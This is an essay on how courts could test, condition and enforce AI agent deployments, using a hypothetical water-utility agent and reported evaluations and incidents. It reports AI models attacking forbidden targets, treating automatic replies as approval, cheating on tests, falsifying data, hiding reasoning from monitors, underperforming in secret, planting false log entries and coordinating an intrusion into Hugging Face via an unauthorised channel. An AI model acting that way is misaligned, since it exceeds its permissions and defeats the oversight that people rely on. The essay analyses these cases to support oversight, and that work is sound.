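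In the same simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. If the water agency reports that its agent "asks before changing a controller", the judge should find out whether a person answers those requests.

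### Tasks that differ from the real work

OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack targets outside their assignment, and the two models ranked in the opposite order from AISI's simulation. OpenAI gave them extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an easier target that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Both tests could be accurate, because a model may leave one kind of forbidden target alone and attack another. A party that had only one of the tests could call either model safer, depending on which test it had.

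Unrepresentative tasks can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. The water agent would look safer if it were tested only on easy repairs to modern pumps, and more dangerous if it were tested only on emergencies. A judge should be suspicious if the tester can't say where the tasks came from or how they compare with the agent's real work. A random sample of real material avoids much of this problem, which is why the surveillance court could learn from the NSA's sample of messages.

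OpenAI came closer to a real sample by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had earlier given to AI agents. An automated monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, and flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. The difference is much too large to be due to chance. But the monitor can make mistakes, and OpenAI warns that the results are less informative about customers, who use the model differently.

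OpenAI also measured how realistic the replays were by showing another model pairs of records, one real and one replayed with Astra, and asking which was real. The model chose the replay 42.6 per cent of the time; 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. The water agency could apply the whole method to past maintenance jobs, and experienced pump engineers could judge the records.

### Testers who don't try hard enough

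A system can also look less capable than it is because the tester gave it too little time, poor tools or unhelpful instructions. In a summary of its research, AISI reports that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent can use changes its measured capability. This matters when an agency claims that an AI agent cannot do something, such as get around its permissions.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would break through. In December, AISI announced that two models had done so. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it was able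 to finish.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, none of the 12 would have succeeded, suggesting a success rate below about 25 per cent. With enough time, all 12 succeeded, which supports a rate of at least 78 per cent. The clearest sign that a test was too weak is a success rate that was still rising when the tester stopped adding time.

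Zero Energy also had faults that made the models look more dangerous. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that an error in a router's settings gave them access to internal services that they should have had to work to reach. There were no human defenders to notice the attack, and AISI had turned off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. AISI describes its results as showing the models' minimum capabilities. That is reasonable for their skill at finding and using flaws, which better tools might improve, but a company with alert staff could be harder to break into than Zero Energy.

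### Scoring choices

Two people can report very different results from the same test runs. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "50 per cent time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent completes half the time. The figure doesn't mean the agent can work unsupervised for that long. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

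The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which produced an estimate of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Excluding runs with cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because METR then had no data for several of the longest tasks. Counting cheating as success produced an estimate of more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

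A lawyer could quote 11.3 hours to make the model seem weak or 270 hours to make it seem powerful. The cheating may matter more than any of the scores to a court worried about containment, because it is direct evidence that the model broke rules to finish a task.

The water agency would face similar choices. Suppose it makes 300 runs. The agent stops a pump in three, and the replica crashes in another 12. If the agency leaves out the crashes as equipment trouble, the failure rate is three in 288, or about 1 per cent. If the agent caused all the crashes, the rate is 15 in 300, or 5 per cent. A judge should check whether the reported total is smaller than the number of runs the agency started, and ask whether the agency wrote its rule for excluding runs before it saw the results.

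### Systems that behave differently when tested

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test, partly from the steering wheel, which hardly moves while a car drives on rollers in a laboratory. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

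A thousand more laboratory tests would have given the same false result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The 3/n rule does not account for this kind of error, because it is valid only if the system behaves the same way in the test as in use.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat on emissions tests, so investigators could look for the instructions and the people responsible. Current AI models can often detect when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result even if nobody intended it.

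Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before release. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, so a test of 300 runs would have had a 60 per cent chance of missing the problem. When the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause, Apollo found no falsification in 20,000 runs, which puts the rate below about 1 in 6,700 with 95 per cent confidence. But across Apollo's tests, the model's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 41 per cent of samples at one setting and 51 per cent at a higher one. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

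A tester can check whether awareness of being tested affected the results by separating the runs in which the model mentioned a test from those in which it didn't. When OpenAI excluded the runs that mentioned a test from its replayed coding tasks, Astra had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53 per cent fewer across all the tasks. This is reassuring, but the model may have recognised a test in the remaining runs without saying so. Comparing test results with records of real use, as the Volkswagen researchers did, is a stronger check when such records exist.

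METR says it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The concern is legitimate, since GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. But if a court treated both good and bad results as signs of danger, no developer could win. Anyone who alleges that a clean result is misleading should have to point to other evidence, such as the model behaving differently in disguised tests than in obvious ones.

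A model can also mistake a real system for a simulated one. Anthropic describes four incidents in which it told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error had connected them to the real internet. So if a developer argues that its agent attacks only systems it believes are simulated, the judge still has to ask how reliably the agent can tell simulated systems from real ones.

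### A model's written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. This text is useful evidence of what information the model was working with, though it can look like an admission or a defense. In AISI's simulation, Astra's reasoning referred to the limits of the exercise in every run of one group, yet the model often went on to attack targets outside those limits. The developer would struggle to argue that the model had overlooked them.

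The model's saved reasoning is weaker evidence of why it acted. A sentence such as "the pump must restart to finish the patch" may come before a restart without having caused it. An expert can test this by deleting the sentence from the reasoning and checking how often the model still restarts the pump. Interpretability researchers test internal signals in much the same way.

When a model's written reasoning looks innocent, it deserves less weight as evidence than when it looks incriminating. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information and could do more tasks without writing any reasoning. Telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write much less. When OpenAI instructed it to underperform in secret, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. These were mostly artificial tests in which OpenAI pushed the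 model to hide something. They show that innocent-looking reasoning can't rule out a hidden problem, but they don't prove that Astra hides things in ordinary work.

Training also affects the value of this evidence. If a developer penalises a model for writing about forbidden actions, the model may stop writing about them but still carry them out. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, and OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra. A judge should ask for sworn evidence about whether the developer trained the model this way.

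A model's own explanation, given afterwards, is the weakest evidence of how it behaves. Anthropic's researchers found that a model misdescribed how it had done a simple sum. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports on a later AISI study in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of hacking tests and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, their answers often did not disclose these attempts.

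Outside testers do not always get a model's full reasoning. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had access to it for three Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5 (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). A court that wants to rely on a chain of thought should order the complete original, because a summary could leave out an important sentence.

### Questions for whoever ran the test

The tester's independence also needs checking. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it also says the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A lawyer with no technical training could ask a tester the following questions in cross-examination.

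| Question | Answer that should worry a judge |
|---|---|
| Which version did you test, and with which tools, instructions and permissions? | An earlier version, or settings that differ from the agent's real ones |
| Who chose the tasks, and from what? | The developer, from jobs the agent already did well |
| How many different situations did you test? | Ten, repeated 30 times each |
| When did you decide how many runs to make? | After seeing the first results |
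| What happened when you gave the agent more time or better tools? | Nobody tried |
| How many runs did you start, and how many are in your total? | The numbers differ, and nobody recorded why |
| How often did the model mention being tested, and how did it behave in the other runs? | Nobody checked |
| Could the developer change or block your report? | Yes, including its conclusions |
| How many failures would have led you to advise against the deployment? | The tester had not set a number |

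## Writing conditions that can be checked, and reading the records afterwards

If the testers' answers persuade a judge to allow the water agent, the judge still has to write an order that an engineer can follow and a court can enforce. An order to "operate the agent safely" would meet neither requirement, because the parties could argue indefinitely about whether a particular patch was safe.

### An order specific enough to obey

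Rule 65(d) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires every injunction to give reasons, state its terms specifically and describe "in reasonable detail" what it requires or forbids. The judge must put that description in the order itself instead of referring to the complaint or another document. English practice similarly requires an injunction to set out clearly what the respondent must or must not do.

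Disobeying an injunction can lead to fines or prison, and it is unfair to punish people for breaking a command they could not understand. In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association* (1967), a judge ordered a dockworkers' union to comply with an arbitrator's award. The union's lawyer asked what the order required and got no clear answer. The judge later fined the union $100,000 a day, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision because the judge had not specified in the order what the union had to do.

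*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) applied the same principle to a technical order. The Federal Trade Commission had told a medical laboratory to adopt a data-security programme "reasonably designed" to protect patients' information. The appeals court imagined a hearing to enforce the order, at which the Commission's expert would testify that a reasonable programme needs a certain safeguard and the laboratory's expert would disagree. The judge would have no basis in the order for choosing between them, so the court threw the order out. An order to keep an AI agent "reasonably secure" would have the same defect.

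A precise prohibition can be easier to evade. If the order forbids the agent to "patch" a controller without permission, the agency might call the next change a "configuration update". A judge who approves a deployment can avoid most of this problem by listing what the agent may do and forbidding everything else. Such a list is harder to impose in an injunction against a company, which is normally free to do whatever the law does not prohibit.

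Rule 65(d) covers injunctions rather than approvals, but its standard makes sense for both. A dispute over an approval's conditions would also raise the question of whether the agency had done what the judge ordered.

### A draft approval for the water agent

Suppose the agent will work at 50 utilities, each with two pump controllers. The approval could contain nine conditions:

1. The agency may use only the model whose weights, system prompt, tool list and permissions match the four hashes printed in this order.
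2. The agent may read data from the 100 controllers in the attached list, install or remove patches that carry the manufacturer's digital signature, and restart a controller to complete either task. It may not send them any other command or connect to any other machine at a utility.
3. Before the agent installs a patch that it could not remove within 15 minutes, or restarts a controller while its pump is running, a named engineer at the utility must approve that step.
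4. This approval relies on 3,000 different repair jobs on replica controllers, 750 on each of four makes, in which the approved version stopped no pump. The agency must keep a record of every run it started and let the court's expert repeat any 100 jobs.
5. The agent may change no more than ten controllers a day. It must install each new patch at one utility first, wait 24 hours, and then install it at no more than five utilities a day.
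6. The agency must send every log entry within one minute to a custodian that neither the agency nor the developer controls. The custodian must keep the log for five years after this approval ends.
7. The agency must telephone the utility within one hour, and write to the court within 24 hours, if a pump stops unexpectedly within a day of a change by the agent, if the agent tries to reach an unlisted machine, or if the log has a gap of more than five minutes. Time runs from the first alert or record of the event, whether or not anyone knows the cause.
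8. This approval and the agent's credentials expire at noon on the 90th day. If the agent is in the middle of a repair, an engineer at the utility must take over.
9. The agency must apply again before it changes the weights, tools or permissions, or adds a controller. It may correct the system prompt if it first repeats 300 of the test jobs without a pump stopping and sends the court the results and the new hash.

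| Condition | Who can check it | Record | Sign of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Version | The court's expert | Hashes that the server reports through attestation | A hash does not match |
| 2. Systems and actions | The utility's engineer | Controller and firewall records | The agent sent an unlisted command |
| 3. Human approval | The utility | Engineer's name, the step and both times | The step came before the approval |
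| 4. Tests | The court's expert | Register of runs, and the repeated jobs | Missing run numbers, or unexpected failures |
| 5. Rate limits | The custodian | Times and places of changes | An eleventh change in one day |
| 6. Log | The custodian | Entry numbers and arrival times | A missing or late entry |
| 7. Incident notice | The utility and the court | Pump alarms, compared with notices | An alarm without a notice |
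| 8. Expiry | The utility | Firewall record after noon | A successful login |
| 9. Changes | The court's expert | Current hashes and the court file | A new hash without an application or notice |

The third condition needs a further check, because an engineer may approve requests without reading them. If the record shows 40 approvals, each within two seconds of the request, the engineer probably didn't really review them, even though the utility has a signature for every step. AISI's simulation had a similar problem when an automatic reply answered the agent's requests for permission.

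With no failures in 3,000 independent jobs, the tests rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,000. The agent may make up to 900 changes in 90 days, so at that rate the utilities should expect about one failure during the approval. For any single make, 750 jobs rule out only rates above 1 in 250. If the expert repeats 100 jobs and three pumps stop, the agency should have to explain the difference, because at a true rate of 1 in 1,000, three or more failures in 100 jobs would happen by chance less than once in 5,000 attempts.

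Under the rate limits, a new patch would take 11 days to reach all 50 utilities, so the last would receive it ten days after the first. At the invented attack risk of 0.2 per cent a day used earlier, that delay adds a risk of about 2 per cent for that utility. But a bad patch that causes trouble within a day would affect one utility instead of 50.

An agency could satisfy all nine conditions and still cause harm, for example by installing a faulty patch that the manufacturer had signed. The conditions let the court check whether the agency has kept to the limits it agreed to, but not whether those limits are sufficient. The judge can reconsider the limits after 90 days, using the record of up to 900 real changes.

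### What makes a log trustworthy

Most of these checks depend on records, which may be incomplete, altered, in the wrong hands or wrongly timed.

Numbering the log entries exposes a deletion, because entry 4,117 would follow entry 4,115. Numbering can't reveal an action that the system never recorded, so somebody has to compare the log with a separate record. If the agent's log contains 897 changes and the controllers' own records contain 900, either the log is missing three changes or someone other than the agent made them.

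A hash chain can reveal alterations. The logging program calculates each entry's hash from the new entry and the previous hash together:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, followed by entry n)

If someone later edits entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Whoever controls the log could recalculate the entire chain to hide the edit, but the new chain would not match a hash that an outsider already held. If the agency sent the latest hash to the court every hour, it could secretly rewrite only the entries added since the last hash it sent.

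The records are more secure with an independent custodian, such as a commercial archive or a technical committee like the one that supervised Microsoft. The agent should not have permission to write to the archive. A separate gateway between the agent and the utility should record each command as it passes, because the agent might be able to falsify records on its own machine.

Clock errors can make a cause appear to come after its effect. Suppose a controller's record puts a pump failure at 14:03:10, and the agent's log puts its restart command at 14:03:40. The agent seems blameless, but if its clock was one minute fast, the agent sent the command at 14:02:40, half a minute before the failure, and may have caused it. The order should require both machines to check their clocks against the same source and record any difference.

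### The EU's rules on logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and significant changes, and monitor how the system works. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

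Under the Digital Omnibus, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as machinery, that already need safety checks under other EU laws. The listed uses include safety components in water supply, but Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The water agent's developer could therefore argue that the logging rules do not cover the agent, even though its patches can stop a pump.

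Six months may be too short a time to keep logs. The NSA's false description of its alert list went uncorrected for more than two years, so a log kept for six months would have lost most of the evidence. The water agent's log for five years would fit on one ordinary hard drive, since 10,000 actions a day at 100 kilobytes an entry would take up about 1.8 terabytes. The Act also does not require an independent custodian or a hash chain.

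Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, but within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline in the draft approval runs from the first alert instead, because an operator may take weeks to recognise what an alert means.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

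OpenAI had such alerts before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, a monitoring tool raised one on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alert on 5 July led OpenAI to take a compromised system offline, but the evaluations resumed two days later. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on these and other warnings.

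Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack, and had found the address of an OpenAI system in its own investigation. The match was strong evidence because the two companies had kept their records separately.

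The draft approval's seventh condition would have required OpenAI to notify a court by 28 June, almost two weeks before the intrusion, if the first alert involved an unlisted machine. But OpenAI's staff had looked at the alert and let the run continue, so a notice would have helped only if someone outside the company had questioned that decision.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

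The investigators' two main sources were a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and written in their reasoning. To test how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the margin of error on that figure is about six percentage points. A court could use the same method to test the water agent's log against the controllers' records.

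Several things remained uncertain:

- The transcripts did not give the time of each action. The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI.
- At least 96 transcripts, more than 7 per cent, contained false entries that agents had created on purpose. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes the ones that the team saw as easily noticed tests.
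- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed the board significantly, but could not rule it out.
- Some agents had also communicated elsewhere, and the copy did not include those messages.

The two reports also differ on points that would matter in court. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their test, whereas METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found false entries in the transcripts it received. Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs, so a judge would have to ask which logs each witness had examined.

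### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI gave the investigators a great deal of material. It planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, for six days in all. The investigators interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services without charge.

OpenAI also limited the investigation. It agreed with the investigators on seven questions, which did not cover how well its safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems, or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the material dating from 7 July or later, but the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems continued until 19 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents'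 reasoning.

The investigators could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They could read what the model had done but could not test how it would behave on a changed task. Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, and the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, a model that had also run some of the agents in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes in this work that went unnoticed for some time, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive.

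Readers criticised these terms in comments on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and decide whether to invite the investigators again. METR acknowledges that it considered how its wording might affect companies' willingness to allow future investigations, but stands by its conclusions. The criticism is a fair reason not to use the report in place of a court's own inquiry, but it is less persuasive against the main counts, which rest on a large body of records and which OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate.

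A judge can order broader access than a company will offer voluntarily. The expert could choose which period to examine and which questions to ask, and the order could protect trade secrets without letting the company edit the conclusions. If the expert needs AI to help read the records, they should use a model from another developer and check a random sample by hand.

### When courts presume that the computer was right

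METR treated its records as possibly false and tested them. In English criminal courts, by contrast, the law presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could use its records. Law Gazette reports that the Post Office wanted the rule removed and the Law Commission recommended its repeal in 1997. After the repeal, the common-law presumption that a computer was operating properly took its place.

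Meanwhile, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster who ran the branch of theft or false accounting. More than 900 subpostmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, contrasts this with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. The average had risen from about eight a year to more than 50. That increase should have led someone to ask whether the software was causing the shortfalls, but each court saw only one defendant's case.

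In 2010, a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her expert had asked for more data from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, than the Post Office provided. In 2019, a High Court judge found that errors in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's. An Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more when it took effect on 24 May 2024.

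Even accurate software can mislead a court this way. If theft occurred at 50 of 10,000 branches and the software showed a false shortfall at another 50, it would be right for 99.5 per cent of branches. But a prosecutor who looked only at branches with shortfalls would be wrong half the time, because half of those shortfalls would be false.

The Ministry of Justice sought views on reform in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (January 2025). It had earlier blamed the wrongful convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, as quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing. It argued that changing the presumption would not prevent such failures, and warned that requiring extra proof could slow trials. Failure to disclose evidence was a large part of the problem, but the presumption made it worse, because a prosecutor who does not have to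 prove that the software works has less reason to look for its faults.

In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would bring back section 69, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by the law reform charity JUSTICE, supported the amendment and also pointed to the risks of AI and deepfakes. The presumption was still in force at the time of the Lords debate on 10 March. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot said he expected the minister to deal with the problem through court rules instead of legislation. Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could challenge a faulty system without proper access to it. A case about Capture, the Post Office's system before Horizon, was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it.

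PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project, proposes requiring prosecutors to prove that software is reliable, with the closest scrutiny for complex probabilistic systems and the lightest for regulated devices that follow fixed rules. This would save time on routine evidence. But the Alcotest, one of these regulated devices, had a fault that only a review of the code revealed. Defendants should therefore be able to ask for the code and error records even under the lightest scrutiny.

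Legal 500 describes a proposal for how Ontario's civil courts would handle AI-generated evidence. If a party challenges the evidence's authenticity, the court would exclude it unless the other side shows that its value as proof outweighs the unfair harm it could cause.

In the water case, suppose the agent's log records that an engineer raised the chlorine dose, and she denies it. The agency should have to prove that the log is complete and unaltered before using it against her, because the agency chose the system and she cannot inspect it. The court can be less strict if the log records that the agent raised the dose, because an agency has little reason to invent evidence against itself. The agency should still be allowed to show that the entry is wrong.

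### Contempt

If the records show a breach, a judge can hold the agency in contempt. Civil contempt is meant to make someone obey or to compensate the person they harmed. For example, the judge could fine the agency $20,000 a day until it hands over a missing log. The Supreme Court held in *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper* (1949) that civil contempt does not require a deliberate breach, so the agency could not avoid a contempt finding by showing that the agent had exceeded its limits on its own.

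The wording of the order also matters when a court considers contempt, because *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019) rules out civil contempt where there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order prohibited the conduct. An eleventh controller change in a day clearly breaches a limit of ten, but there would nearly always be doubt about whether conduct breached an order to "operate safely".

Criminal contempt punishes a deliberate breach that has already happened, and it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A judge cannot avoid these protections just by announcing the fine for each breach in advance. In *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a Virginia judge had done this for violations of a strike injunction. The Supreme Court held that $52 million of these fines were criminal penalties, so the union had a right to a jury trial.

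Fines may also have little effect on a government agency. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor who studied contempt cases against US federal agencies, found in 2018 that higher courts almost always blocked penalties, but that officials tried hard to avoid the embarrassment of a contempt finding. If a private developer runs the agent's servers, the judge should make it a party to the order, because a developer has more reason than an agency to fear a fine.

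### Suspension and deletion

Suspension works faster than a fine, and the order can make it automatic. Suppose the order suspends the agent after three pump stoppages in 900 changes. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 6 per cent chance of suspension, compared with over 99 per cent if the rate is 1 in 100. If one stoppage could make people ill, the limit should be one, but the agent with the 1 in 1,000 rate would then have about a 59 per cent chance of suspension.

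The utilities should be able to block the agent at their own firewalls, so that suspension does not depend on the agency or developer. The order should also specify what state to leave the pumps in, such as manual control, if suspension interrupts a patch.

A court or regulator may require a company to delete a model. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos. Deletion takes away what the company gained by breaking the law, but it works only if the company can find every copy of the model, including copies that have been trained further.

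OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face intrusion shows how hard it can be to shut down every version of a model. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models by 23 July, but it found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July. It also stopped running and training models derived from the model mainly responsible for the intrusion. If a model's weights are public, a court cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

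Deletion can also destroy evidence. An expert who wants to know whether the water agent would stop the same pump again needs the exact version that stopped it. The judge should first order the developer to stop using the model and give an encrypted copy to a custodian, with its hash in the court file. The experts can then test the copy in isolation, and the judge can order it deleted after any appeals.

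If an agency loses its logs, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge order measures to repair the harm to the other side's case. But the judge can presume that the lost records were unfavourable only if the agency meant to deprive the other side of them, so carelessness is not enough. The approval should therefore state that any unexplained gap in the logs suspends the agent, whether or not it was deliberate.

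### When the harm is irreversible

A court order cannot undo an illness or make people forget information they have read. In *M v. Home Office* (1993), the British government had sent M, an asylum seeker, back to Zaire and then disobeyed a judge's order to return him to Britain. The House of Lords held the Home Secretary in contempt, which established that ministers must obey such orders, but the ruling did not bring M back.

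A court can still limit further damage. After an intrusion, it can order a company to warn the people whose information its agents copied, pay for replacing passwords and preserve its records. If the water agent had delivered too much chlorine, a judge could order safe drinking water, medical checks and a search for the same fault at the other 49 utilities. To make those orders, the judge would need to know which controllers the agent changed and when.

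The judge could secure money for compensation in advance by requiring the developer, as a condition of approval, to hold insurance or pay into a fund. Injured residents could claim from the fund without waiting for the agency and the developer to settle who was at fault. If no insurer would cover the deployment at any price, the judge would have a reason to re-examine the agency's risk estimate before the agent installed its first patch.
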